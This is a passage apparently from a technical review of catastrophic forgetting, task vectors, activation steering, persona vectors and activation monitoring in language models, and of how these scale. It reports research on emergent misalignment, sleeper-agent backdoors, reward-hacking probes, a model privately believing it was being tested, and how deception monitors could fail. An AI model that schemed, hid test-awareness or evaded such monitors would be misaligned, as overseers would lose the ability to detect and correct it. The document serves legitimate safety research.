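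Earlier training made at least as much difference as size. LLaMA 7B had an MMLU forgetting score of 34.6%, while Alpaca 7B, the same model after some general instruction training, scored 18.1%. The effect isn't consistent, since BLOOMZ, a further-trained version of BLOOM, forgot more than BLOOM did.

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, corrected for guessing and tracked individual questions. This matters because an average hides forgetting whenever a model learns one fact and loses another. They counted the questions that a model answered correctly before a training stage and wrongly after it, then subtracted the number expected from lucky guesses:

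(1 − accuracy before) / (*k* − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

where *k* is the number of options. Across nearly 30 combinations of model and training, they found less forgetting than the earlier literature had led them to expect. Larger models forgot somewhat less when developers continued pretraining on code or mathematics, and also when they trained models to follow instructions. Heavy reasoning training of models that already followed instructions showed no clear pattern. These comparisons use models that companies actually released, so the training differs in more ways than size.

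*Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) also reports that larger models kept more of their pretraining progress during fine-tuning, while the smaller ones lost up to 80% of it.

### Size against training data

More training data seems to make forgetting worse, while more parameters seem to reduce it. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter. A small model trained on a very large amount of text approaches that limit, after which it can learn something new only by overwriting something old. They trained a 6-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, or 17,000 tokens per parameter, and then fine-tuned it on Spanish. Every improvement in Spanish made its English worse. The same kind of model trained on only 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without getting worse at English, provided the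 fine-tuning also penalised changes to its existing predictions.

Among models with equal pretraining loss, the larger ones forgot less. Small commercial models may therefore forget a lot because developers often train them on far more text per parameter to keep running costs low, rather than because they are small. Ramasesh and colleagues found that longer pretraining reduced forgetting. This seems to conflict with that explanation, but their image networks may never have come close to capacity.

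Reminding models of the old material reduced forgetting more than increasing their size did. Marek and colleagues had the model generate text before fine-tuning, then penalised it during fine-tuning for changing its predictions on that text. This nearly eliminated forgetting except in models that were close to full. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* likewise reports that making original training data just 1% of the fine-tuning mixture reduced forgetting. In the two-weight example, reminders lead training to the solution that serves both tasks. Much of the forgetting in large models therefore comes from how developers train them and isn't a sign that the abilities can't coexist.

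However, large pretrained models still need practice on old examples to retain earlier tasks. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) describes tests on large models that control robots. One of them, GR00T N1.5, learned ten tasks one after another. On one set of tasks, its success rate on earlier tasks fell by about 75 percentage points when it trained only on the current task, and by less than 1 point when it also practised on stored examples. When only 2% of the old data was stored, the large models lost 10 to 20 points, while small models trained from scratch lost 40 to 50.

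A few steps of fine-tuning brought back skills that the robot models seemed to have forgotten. As with unlearning, a low score doesn't prove that the ability is gone. Harmon and colleagues saw something similar when models specialised for coding answered ordinary questions and then went on to write code, which made their answers hard to score. Kumar and colleagues expect fractured and entangled networks to be bad at continual learning, but a test of that prediction would have to distinguish real overwriting from low scores that occur even though the ability remains.

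### How far the features move

The evidence on size is more contradictory for networks trained from scratch. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2022) reports that width strongly reduces forgetting. Wenger and others replied in 2023 that the benefit disappears with longer training. Lee (2024), in *The Impact of Model Size on Catastrophic Forgetting in Online Continual Learning*, found that larger image classifiers were less accurate overall when they learned classes in sequence. The largest classifier forgot the most when the images arrived as a stream and the least when it could train on each group of classes in full.

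Graldi and colleagues explain much of this conflict by how strongly a network changes its features during training. The two extremes are *lazy* and *rich* training. In lazy training, each weight moves so little that the network's internal features barely change, and the network fits the new task by combining existing features differently. In rich training, the features change substantially.

Under a common way of setting the starting weights and learning rates, a network becomes lazier as it gets wider, meaning that its features change less during training, because each of its many weights has to move less. Graldi and colleagues found that width reduced forgetting under these settings, but not when they adjusted the settings so that features changed equally strongly at every width. Longer training also changes the features more, which would explain why Wenger and others saw the advantage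 of width disappear.

Width protected old tasks in these networks by leaving old features unchanged, so it doesn't automatically give each task its own space. But a network that never changes its features can't learn new ones. On a scale of feature learning from 0 (lazy) to 1 (rich), the best balance in one image task was about 0.1, regardless of width. Strong feature learning was worthwhile only when successive tasks were very similar.

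The experiments used small image networks without pretraining, and nobody seems to have measured how far the features moved in the BLOOMZ models. But the explanation probably applies in part to pretrained models too. A pretrained model already has features that suit most new tasks, so fine-tuning can leave them mostly unchanged. Marek and colleagues also found that a lower learning rate during fine-tuning reduces forgetting, though the model then needs many more steps to learn the new material.

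### Adding and subtracting tasks

If fine-tuning on different tasks changes a network's weights in separate ways, it should be possible to combine the changes by adding them. Let θ₀ be the weights of a pretrained model and θ₁ its weights after fine-tuning on task 1. The difference, τ₁ = θ₁ − θ₀, is the *task vector*. Adding it to the original weights gives the model the new skill, and subtracting it can weaken a skill the model already has. Merging means adding several task vectors at once.

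Guillermo Ortiz-Jimenez and others defined in 2023 what it takes for this to work without interference, and called the property weight disentanglement. For two tasks, a model with the weights θ₀ + τ₁ + τ₂ should behave

- like θ₀ + τ₁ on inputs from task 1,
- like θ₀ + τ₂ on inputs from task 2, and
- like θ₀ on everything else.

This is a strict form of the decomposability that the entanglement claim denies, because it requires each change to affect only its own task. The two tasks can still use the same weights, and their task vectors can overlap completely, as long as neither vector changes the network's output on the other task's inputs. In the two-weight network, for example, a task vector of (0.6, −0.8) alters both weights that task B uses but doesn't change the output for task B, because B's input is at right angles to the vector.

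Ortiz-Jimenez and others found that pretrained image models have this property to a useful degree and that networks with random weights do not. They strengthened it by fine-tuning a linear approximation of the model, in which the features can't change. This is the extreme case of lazy training, so the result fits well with Graldi and colleagues' account.

Merging also seems to get easier with size. In 2024, Prateek Yadav and others merged up to eight fine-tuned versions of the same language model, at sizes from 1 to 64 billion parameters, and reported that larger merged models kept more of each version's skill. This is some of the most direct evidence against the idea that larger models mix their abilities more thoroughly, since interference between the updates would reduce those skills. But this may only be because fine-tuning changes a large model slightly, which would make its task vectors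 small and less likely to interfere with each other.

Harmon and colleagues tried merging on released models as a remedy for forgetting, but it did not reliably preserve what the models had learned in earlier training.

### Narrow lessons, broad misbehaviour

Spillover can also change how a model behaves without making it less capable. In 2025, Jan Betley and others fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding exercises in which the assistant supplied code with a security flaw and did not mention it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including some that called for AI to enslave humans or gave malicious advice. On a broader set of questions the figure was about 6%, and the original model gave almost no such answers. The researchers named the effect *emergent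 misalignment*.

As a control, the researchers fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4o on the same kind of flawed code, but in these examples the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. This copy did not become broadly misaligned.

Edward Turner and others produced emergent misalignment by training models on other narrow datasets: bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice on sports. Up to 40% of answers were misaligned. The effect appeared in open models with as few as half a billion parameters, so it is not limited to very large models.

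It is harder to say whether the spillover gets stronger with model size. A larger model usually learns more from the same number of examples, so it could misbehave more on other subjects simply because it had learned the narrow task better. As with removals, a fair comparison would hold success on the target constant. Here, that would mean training the models until they all gave bad medical advice equally often, then measuring their answers on other subjects. The models would also need similar training beforehand, because a developer's earlier efforts to make a model harmless could affect how easily a few thousand examples undo them.

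### Unwanted mixing or a shared concept

Emergent misalignment, in which training on code changes a model's answers about world government, may be a case of generalisation rather than entanglement. The model may have a general concept of a malicious or careless assistant, and the training may have strengthened it. Similarly, a person who learned that someone was secretly sabotaging customers' software would expect worse behaviour from them elsewhere. Hinton and colleagues' network also generalised this way, from chimpanzees liking onions to gorillas liking them. In that case, the spillover wouldn't show that unrelated things share components, though a developer would still want to prevent it.

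Two results favour a shared concept over accidental overlap between coding and other subjects. First, the misalignment depended on the reason for writing flawed code. If accidental overlap were the cause, the reason should matter little, because the code itself is much the same. Second, several kinds of bad advice have produced similar misbehaviour in models from different developers. Accidental overlap should differ from one network to another, so the same training could damage, for example, ethics in one model and grammar in another.

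Comparing models of different sizes could also help test whether misalignment spreads through accidental interference or a shared concept. According to the theory of superposition, accidental interference between two directions should shrink as networks get wider. There is no reason to expect a shared concept to fade, and it might become clearer in a more capable model. If misalignment held steady or grew with size across models that had learned the narrow task equally well, that would be evidence against accidental overlap, though it could easily be misread as evidence that entanglement grows with scale.

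Shone and Dunlap compared neurons before and after fine-tuning, as they had for unlearning. In the models they studied, researchers had deliberately induced backdoors, emergent misalignment or subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the text seems unrelated to that trait. Shone and Dunlap conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had from pretraining. The changed neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that the training had hidden.

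Reuse fits the idea of a shared concept well, since training a model to write flawed code could make it malicious elsewhere by strengthening neurons that already represent malice. But it doesn't rule out accidental mixing, because a neuron with one clear function can still serve unrelated abilities, as the "John" neuron does for password cracking and the Gospels. A stronger test would be to reset only the neurons that fine-tuning changed most and measure each behaviour. If the model still wrote flawed code but stopped giving malicious advice, the two behaviours would be separable. If both disappeared and everything else stayed intact, they would depend on the same concept. If the model also lost an unrelated ability, such as speaking French, the mixing would be of the kind that the entanglement claim describes.

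## Steering and monitoring behaviour

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights for good. Steering leaves the weights alone and changes the activations while the model runs, so a developer can switch it on for one conversation and off for the next. At every token, the developer adds a multiple of one direction to the residual stream at some layer:

*h*′ = *h* + *sv*

Here *h* is the residual stream, *v* is a direction of length 1 for some behaviour, such as politeness, and *s* is the strength of the push. For politeness, a negative *s* makes the model ruder. *SteeringSafety* (2025) uses "entanglement" to mean that a push aimed at one safety behaviour changes another. This is functional entanglement under a different kind of intervention. If mixing grows with scale, the same push should disturb more unrelated behaviour in a larger model.

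### What overlap predicts

Suppose a later layer measures some other feature along a direction *w*, also of length 1. After the push, its reading is

*w* · *h*′ = *w* · *h* + *s*(*w* · *v*)

Steering along *v* changes another feature by the strength of the push times the cosine of the angle between *v* and that feature's direction, so a feature at right angles to *v* doesn't change.

Steering a model by pushing a layer's activations along one feature's direction also shifts the readings of other features. Suppose a layer stores 100,000 features in random directions, an ordinary active feature has strength 1, and the push has strength 10. If the layer is 1,024 numbers wide, a typical reading shifts by 0.31, and about 5,500 absent features pass a threshold of 0.5 and look present. If it is 8,192 wide, a typical reading shifts by 0.11, and probably no absent feature passes the threshold. By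 this estimate, steering has fewer side effects in wider models, as long as the same strength still works.

The formula leaves out a lot, though. Later layers apply nonlinear functions to the changed stream, and the steered model's output becomes part of its later input. In practice, the changes made by steering can also be far larger than any that occurred in training. Some side effects come from the behaviours themselves. For example, a model steered to be brief will be less thorough, even if it represents brevity and thoroughness separately.

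### Side effects in practice

An early study, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), tested 29 sparse autoencoder features in Claude 3 Sonnet, most of them related to social bias or politics, at steering strengths from −20 to 20 on the paper's scale. General knowledge scores held up fairly well between −5 and 5 but fell sharply outside that range.

Steering had side effects even inside the safe range. Turning up a feature for awareness of gender bias raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-abortion answers by 50% and anti-immigration answers by 21.6%. The feature for immigration itself changed anti-immigration answers by only 3.9%.

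Opposition to abortion and opposition to immigration often appear together in political writing, so the model may have learned to associate them, rather than their representations overlapping by accident. Anthropic also found in preliminary tests that prompt instructions had side effects comparable to those of steering. This fits a learned association better than accidental overlap, because a prompt doesn't push the model along a chosen direction.

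Other damage seems to come from steering itself. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that turning up a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, made it refuse more harmless requests and lowered its scores on factual recall and reasoning. Refusals did not cause the lower scores, because the model never refused a benchmark question. Steering an unrelated feature lowered the scores by a similar amount, so the drop is weak evidence of any link between refusal and knowledge.

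A good experiment compares steering along the chosen direction with equally strong steering along other directions. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) did this with directions that make a model carry out a particular task. In a Llama model, the effect was specific to the chosen direction, which had an effect of 0.82, while four others had effects between −0.32 and 0.09. In a Qwen model, it was not specific. The chosen direction had an effect of 0.54, a random one 0.18, and three directions with some structure of their own between 0.61 and 0.67.

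Average scores can hide this kind of failure. According to *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, steering against social stereotypes suppressed stereotyped answers in pretrained models, as intended, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated answers. Goyal and Daumé propose checking separately whether steering preserves fluency and unrelated abilities, whether it preserves behaviours close to the target, and whether those behaviours still hold when the inputs change.

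### Sixty-seven behaviours at once

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) ran the widest survey, *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, which covers 67 behaviours in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each behaviour, they took the model's average activations on prompts that bring it out and subtracted the average on prompts that suppress it. Depending on the model, 47 to 52 of the resulting directions reliably changed the intended behaviour. The researchers applied each direction at five strengths that kept the text coherent, and had another model score every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

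Steering one behaviour significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points across the full range of steering strengths, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. The number of behaviours affected varied widely with the behaviour steered. In the smallest model, it was 36 for initiative and 9 for the detection of harmful intent.

Overlap between steering directions, measured by cosine similarity, explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of five refinements explained 23%. The fit was poor partly because cosine similarity is symmetric and the side effects weren't. Steering Gemma 3 4B towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more, but steering it to admit uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18–26% had opposite signs like these. A low cosine similarity with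 the refusal direction did not indicate that steering was safe either, although developers use it as a check.

About 64% of the variation followed a single pattern, in which the model became more elaborate or more terse. Many of these effects are hard to call *unrelated*, since a model that takes more initiative will also explain more. But the pattern doesn't account for all of them, because roughly half of the significant effects stayed much the same after Ong and colleagues removed it, and answer length explained at most 19%.

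They could predict some side effects without steering at all. From ordinary text, they learned a matrix *W* that estimates how activations at the steering layer carry over to a layer four or five steps later, and a linear probe *r*, a weighted sum of activations, that recognises each behaviour there. The forecast is

side effect ≈ (*Wv*) · *r*

This method adds one stretch of the network to the overlap formula. Among the 10% of side effects it predicted to be largest, it got the direction of the change right 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction. A developer could use these predictions to decide which behaviours to test, but would still need to run the tests.

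### Persona vectors

Many developers would rather steer a model's character than its topic. In 2025, Runjin Chen and others introduced persona vectors, directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as malice, sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait. *Steering at the Source* (2026), for example, defines sycophancy as putting the user's satisfaction first through praise and agreement. The vector is the difference between the model's average activations when it shows the trait and when it doesn't. Subtracting the vector can suppress a trait that fine-tuning introduced by accident, and developers can monitor the trait by measuring how far the activations lie along the vector.

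Harmful behaviours seem unusually easy to steer. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that hallucination, deception and power-seeking were among the most steerable behaviours it tested, while steering often failed to enforce formatting rules such as starting every sentence with a vowel. This is encouraging for detecting deception, but it makes releasing a model's weights riskier, because other people can use the same directions to make the model behave worse.

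Persona vectors are harder to combine. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 vectors, applying up to four at once. With more vectors at once, the traits showed less clearly and the text became less coherent. None of the combination methods tested avoided this. The overlap formula predicts some of this decline, since each added vector also shifts the readings for the others.

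The vectors also depend on how much text the model has trained on. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that they change throughout pretraining, though mostly near the start, and that the changes correspond to different versions of a persona. For instance, the "evil" persona became more sadistic early on. A developer who extracts a vector from one version of a model should probably extract it again for the next version.

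### Steering against simply asking

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built AxBench to compare steering with alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning, using Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. In each test, the model has to follow an ordinary instruction while including a given concept, such as baseball, in its response. Another model scores the response from 0 to 2 on fluency, on following the instruction and on including the concept, and a zero on any of these makes the overall score zero. Prompting scored highest, followed by fine-tuning, while steering with sparse autoencoders did poorly.

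Some of that failure came from bad labels. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabelled autoencoder features by matching them to the tags people put on posts in Stack Exchange forums, and chose a suitable strength for each feature. On several forums' topics, the features steered the 9-billion-parameter model about as well as AxBench's reference result for LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but less well than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as controlled damage, and point out that prompting is a strong baseline because developers train these models to follow prompts.

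Neurons can be used to steer and monitor a model without extra training. Because a neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, Shone and Dunlap treat it as a steering vector that the model already activates in certain contexts. They selected neurons with either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search, using the passages that activate each neuron most, automated descriptions of it, and J-lens readings of what it contributes. In open-weight models, the chosen neurons steered behaviour about as well as trained methods. They usually detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but worse than trained classifiers.

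This is good evidence that the descriptions capture something real about the neurons. If neurons were arbitrary mixtures, choosing them by description should have worked little better than a keyword search. The gap between neurons and trained classifiers is unsurprising, since a classifier can learn the boundary between harmful and harmless text from examples.

Even a useful neuron can have strange effects when pushed hard. The website *Neuron Persona Library* reports an experiment that pushed each of Qwen3-8B's 442,368 MLP neurons up and then down, asking the model "Who are you?" each time. In about 4% of the 884,736 replies, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI, including a smallpox virus. The pushes were 0.5 to 1.25 times the typical length of the whole residual stream. An AI model labelled the replies and no human checked them, so the result is more a curiosity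 than a measurement of side effects.

### Steering as models grow

The few studies that vary model size point in different directions. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, steered the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 towards or away from refusing dangerous requests. The effect shrank with size. They summarise the peak effect as

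*y* = 0.081 + 2.4*e*^(−0.42*x*)

where *x* is the number of parameters in billions. The curve gives about 0.21, 0.09 and 0.08 for the three models, so nearly all of the decline comes between 7 and 13 billion. With three adjustable numbers and three models, the fit can't test whether the curve has the right shape. Ali and colleagues suggest that the extra computation in larger models drowns out the push, but they left stronger pushes to later work.

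*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports the opposite trend in Pythia. The number of steerable concepts rose from 5 out of 23 at 160 million parameters to 9 at 6.9 billion, and the average effect roughly tripled, with little change above 2.8 billion. The Pythia models share their training data, so this comparison isolates the effect of size better than the Llama one does, but its largest model is slightly smaller than the smallest Llama model tested. Both studies measured how strongly models respond to steering, but neither measured side effects, so they don't show how widely the response spreads.

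Ong and colleagues measured how many other behaviours changed when they steered one, and theirs are the only figures here that could support the entanglement claim. On average, about 22 others changed in Gemma 3 4B, about 32 in Gemma 3 12B and about 33 in Qwen2.5 7B. However, they steered each model as strongly as they could without producing broken text. That limit differed substantially between models, so they compare effect sizes only within a model. If the larger Gemma tolerates stronger steering, it will show more side effects even if its representations are no more entangled. A fairer test would steer both Gemma models until the target behaviour had changed by the same amount, then count the side effects.

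### Detectable and separable

Steering, editing or removing a behaviour requires it to be *separable*, so that a developer can change it without changing other behaviours. Monitoring only requires it to be *detectable*, meaning that the activations differ recognisably when the behaviour is present. Similarly, a program that logs keystrokes can detect the word "password" even though its letters also appear in thousands of other words, but removing keys to stop someone from typing it would ruin most other words too.

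A direction that is excellent for reading can be poor for changing. Suppose two numbers in the residual stream hold

(politeness + length, length)

A probe measures politeness perfectly by subtracting the second number from the first, which cancels out length. Its direction is (1, −1), so a developer who steers along it by one unit raises the first number by 1 and lowers the second by 1. The politeness reading goes up by 2, but any later layer that uses the second number now treats the text as shorter.

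Something like this may explain why linear probes in AxBench scored 0.940 out of 1 for detecting concepts but 0.098 out of 2 for steering towards them. Ong and colleagues could also train probes for all 67 behaviours, including the 15 to 20 that they couldn't reliably steer.

The clearest safety example is "sleeper agents", models that Anthropic trained to behave well until a trigger appeared and then pursue a harmful hidden goal. The behaviour survived safety training, but a linear probe could detect when the models were about to misbehave, ranking a bad case above a harmless one more than 99% of the time. The researchers built the probe from generic pairs, such as "yes" and "no" answers to a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, and used no information about the trigger. However, they had planted the behaviour themselves, and a hidden goal that arose by accident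 might be harder to detect.

Probes also need little extra compute, because they reuse work the model has already done. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that linear probes detected jailbreaks about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the model, with almost no extra compute. Retraining only the model's final layer worked better than using a separate classifier a quarter of the model's size. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for detecting when a model cheats on its task to earn a high score.

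Some monitors don't require breaking activations into a list of parts. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions showed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The training rewards accurate rebuilding rather than truthful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

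Premise 4 therefore groups tasks with different requirements. Mixing could grow with scale and make it harder to edit models, steer them and remove knowledge from them, while leaving them about as easy to monitor. Overlap between directions harms monitoring less than steering, because a developer can train a monitor to cancel the overlap, whereas a steering push acts on later layers that stay fixed.

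Fracture may be a bigger danger for monitors than entanglement. If a model has separate mechanisms for deceiving people in emails and in computer code, a probe trained only on emails could miss deception in code. A monitor can also fail when the model represents two different things in the same way. If a character's lie in a novel produces the same activations as a lie to the user, the probe will raise false alarms even if the rest of the network decomposes well.

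### What researchers expect from interpretability

Cammarata is the most prominent of those who think a fairly complete account of a network is within reach. If a network's own neurons are its building blocks, researchers can study it without first training a second network to untangle it. Cammarata expects AI agents to run large numbers of experiments on neurons and circuits, testing explanations as they go. A model's size would then matter less than it does when humans do the analysis, provided that the parts stay readable as models grow.

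In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that simple linear probes detected harmful requests better than probes built on sparse autoencoders, and it cut back its work on autoencoders. Later that year, the team argued that researchers should judge interpretability by progress on practical tasks with measurable results, because a method can produce convincing explanations for years without anyone finding out whether they are useful.

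Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a similar move. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less from reading their output. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models. On Lindsey's account, internal monitoring becomes more urgent as models become more capable, and this argument does not depend on whether full decomposition is possible.

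Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott are more pessimistic about decomposition. In a 2025 essay, they argued that complex systems such as the weather and the brain don't reduce to a few simple mechanisms, and that nobody should expect to compress terabytes of weights into an explanation a person could grasp. Much of their argument is about how much a network contains rather than whether its representations are entangled. They prefer to start with large-scale patterns in a model's activations and work downwards. This approach also leads to probes and steering, so they and the pragmatists would support many of the same experiments.

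Cammarata's essay set off an argument in October 2026 about how useful readable neurons are. He estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, while Hilton estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Both estimates could be right if Hilton means understanding how the parts produce behaviour, because someone could know what every neuron does and still be unable to predict what the model will do.

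Most of the evidence from neurons concerns the words they respond to. The descriptions that Tigges and colleagues tested predict when a neuron will fire, but this is different from predicting what the model will do. In November, testingthewaters raised this objection, asking whether people learn more from such explanations than from the prompt itself. To test this, researchers could give two groups of forecasters the same unfamiliar prompts, including jailbreaks, and ask them to predict what the model will do. One group would also get descriptions of the neurons that fired most strongly. If both groups did equally well, the descriptions would have added nothing to the forecast.

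Audits are the closest to such a test so far. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked AI agents to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and the agents with access to descriptions of its activations did better than those without. Neurons also helped Shone and Dunlap's auditor find hidden behaviours. In both cases the auditor was looking for a fault that someone had planted, which is easier than predicting what an ordinary model will do in an untested situation.
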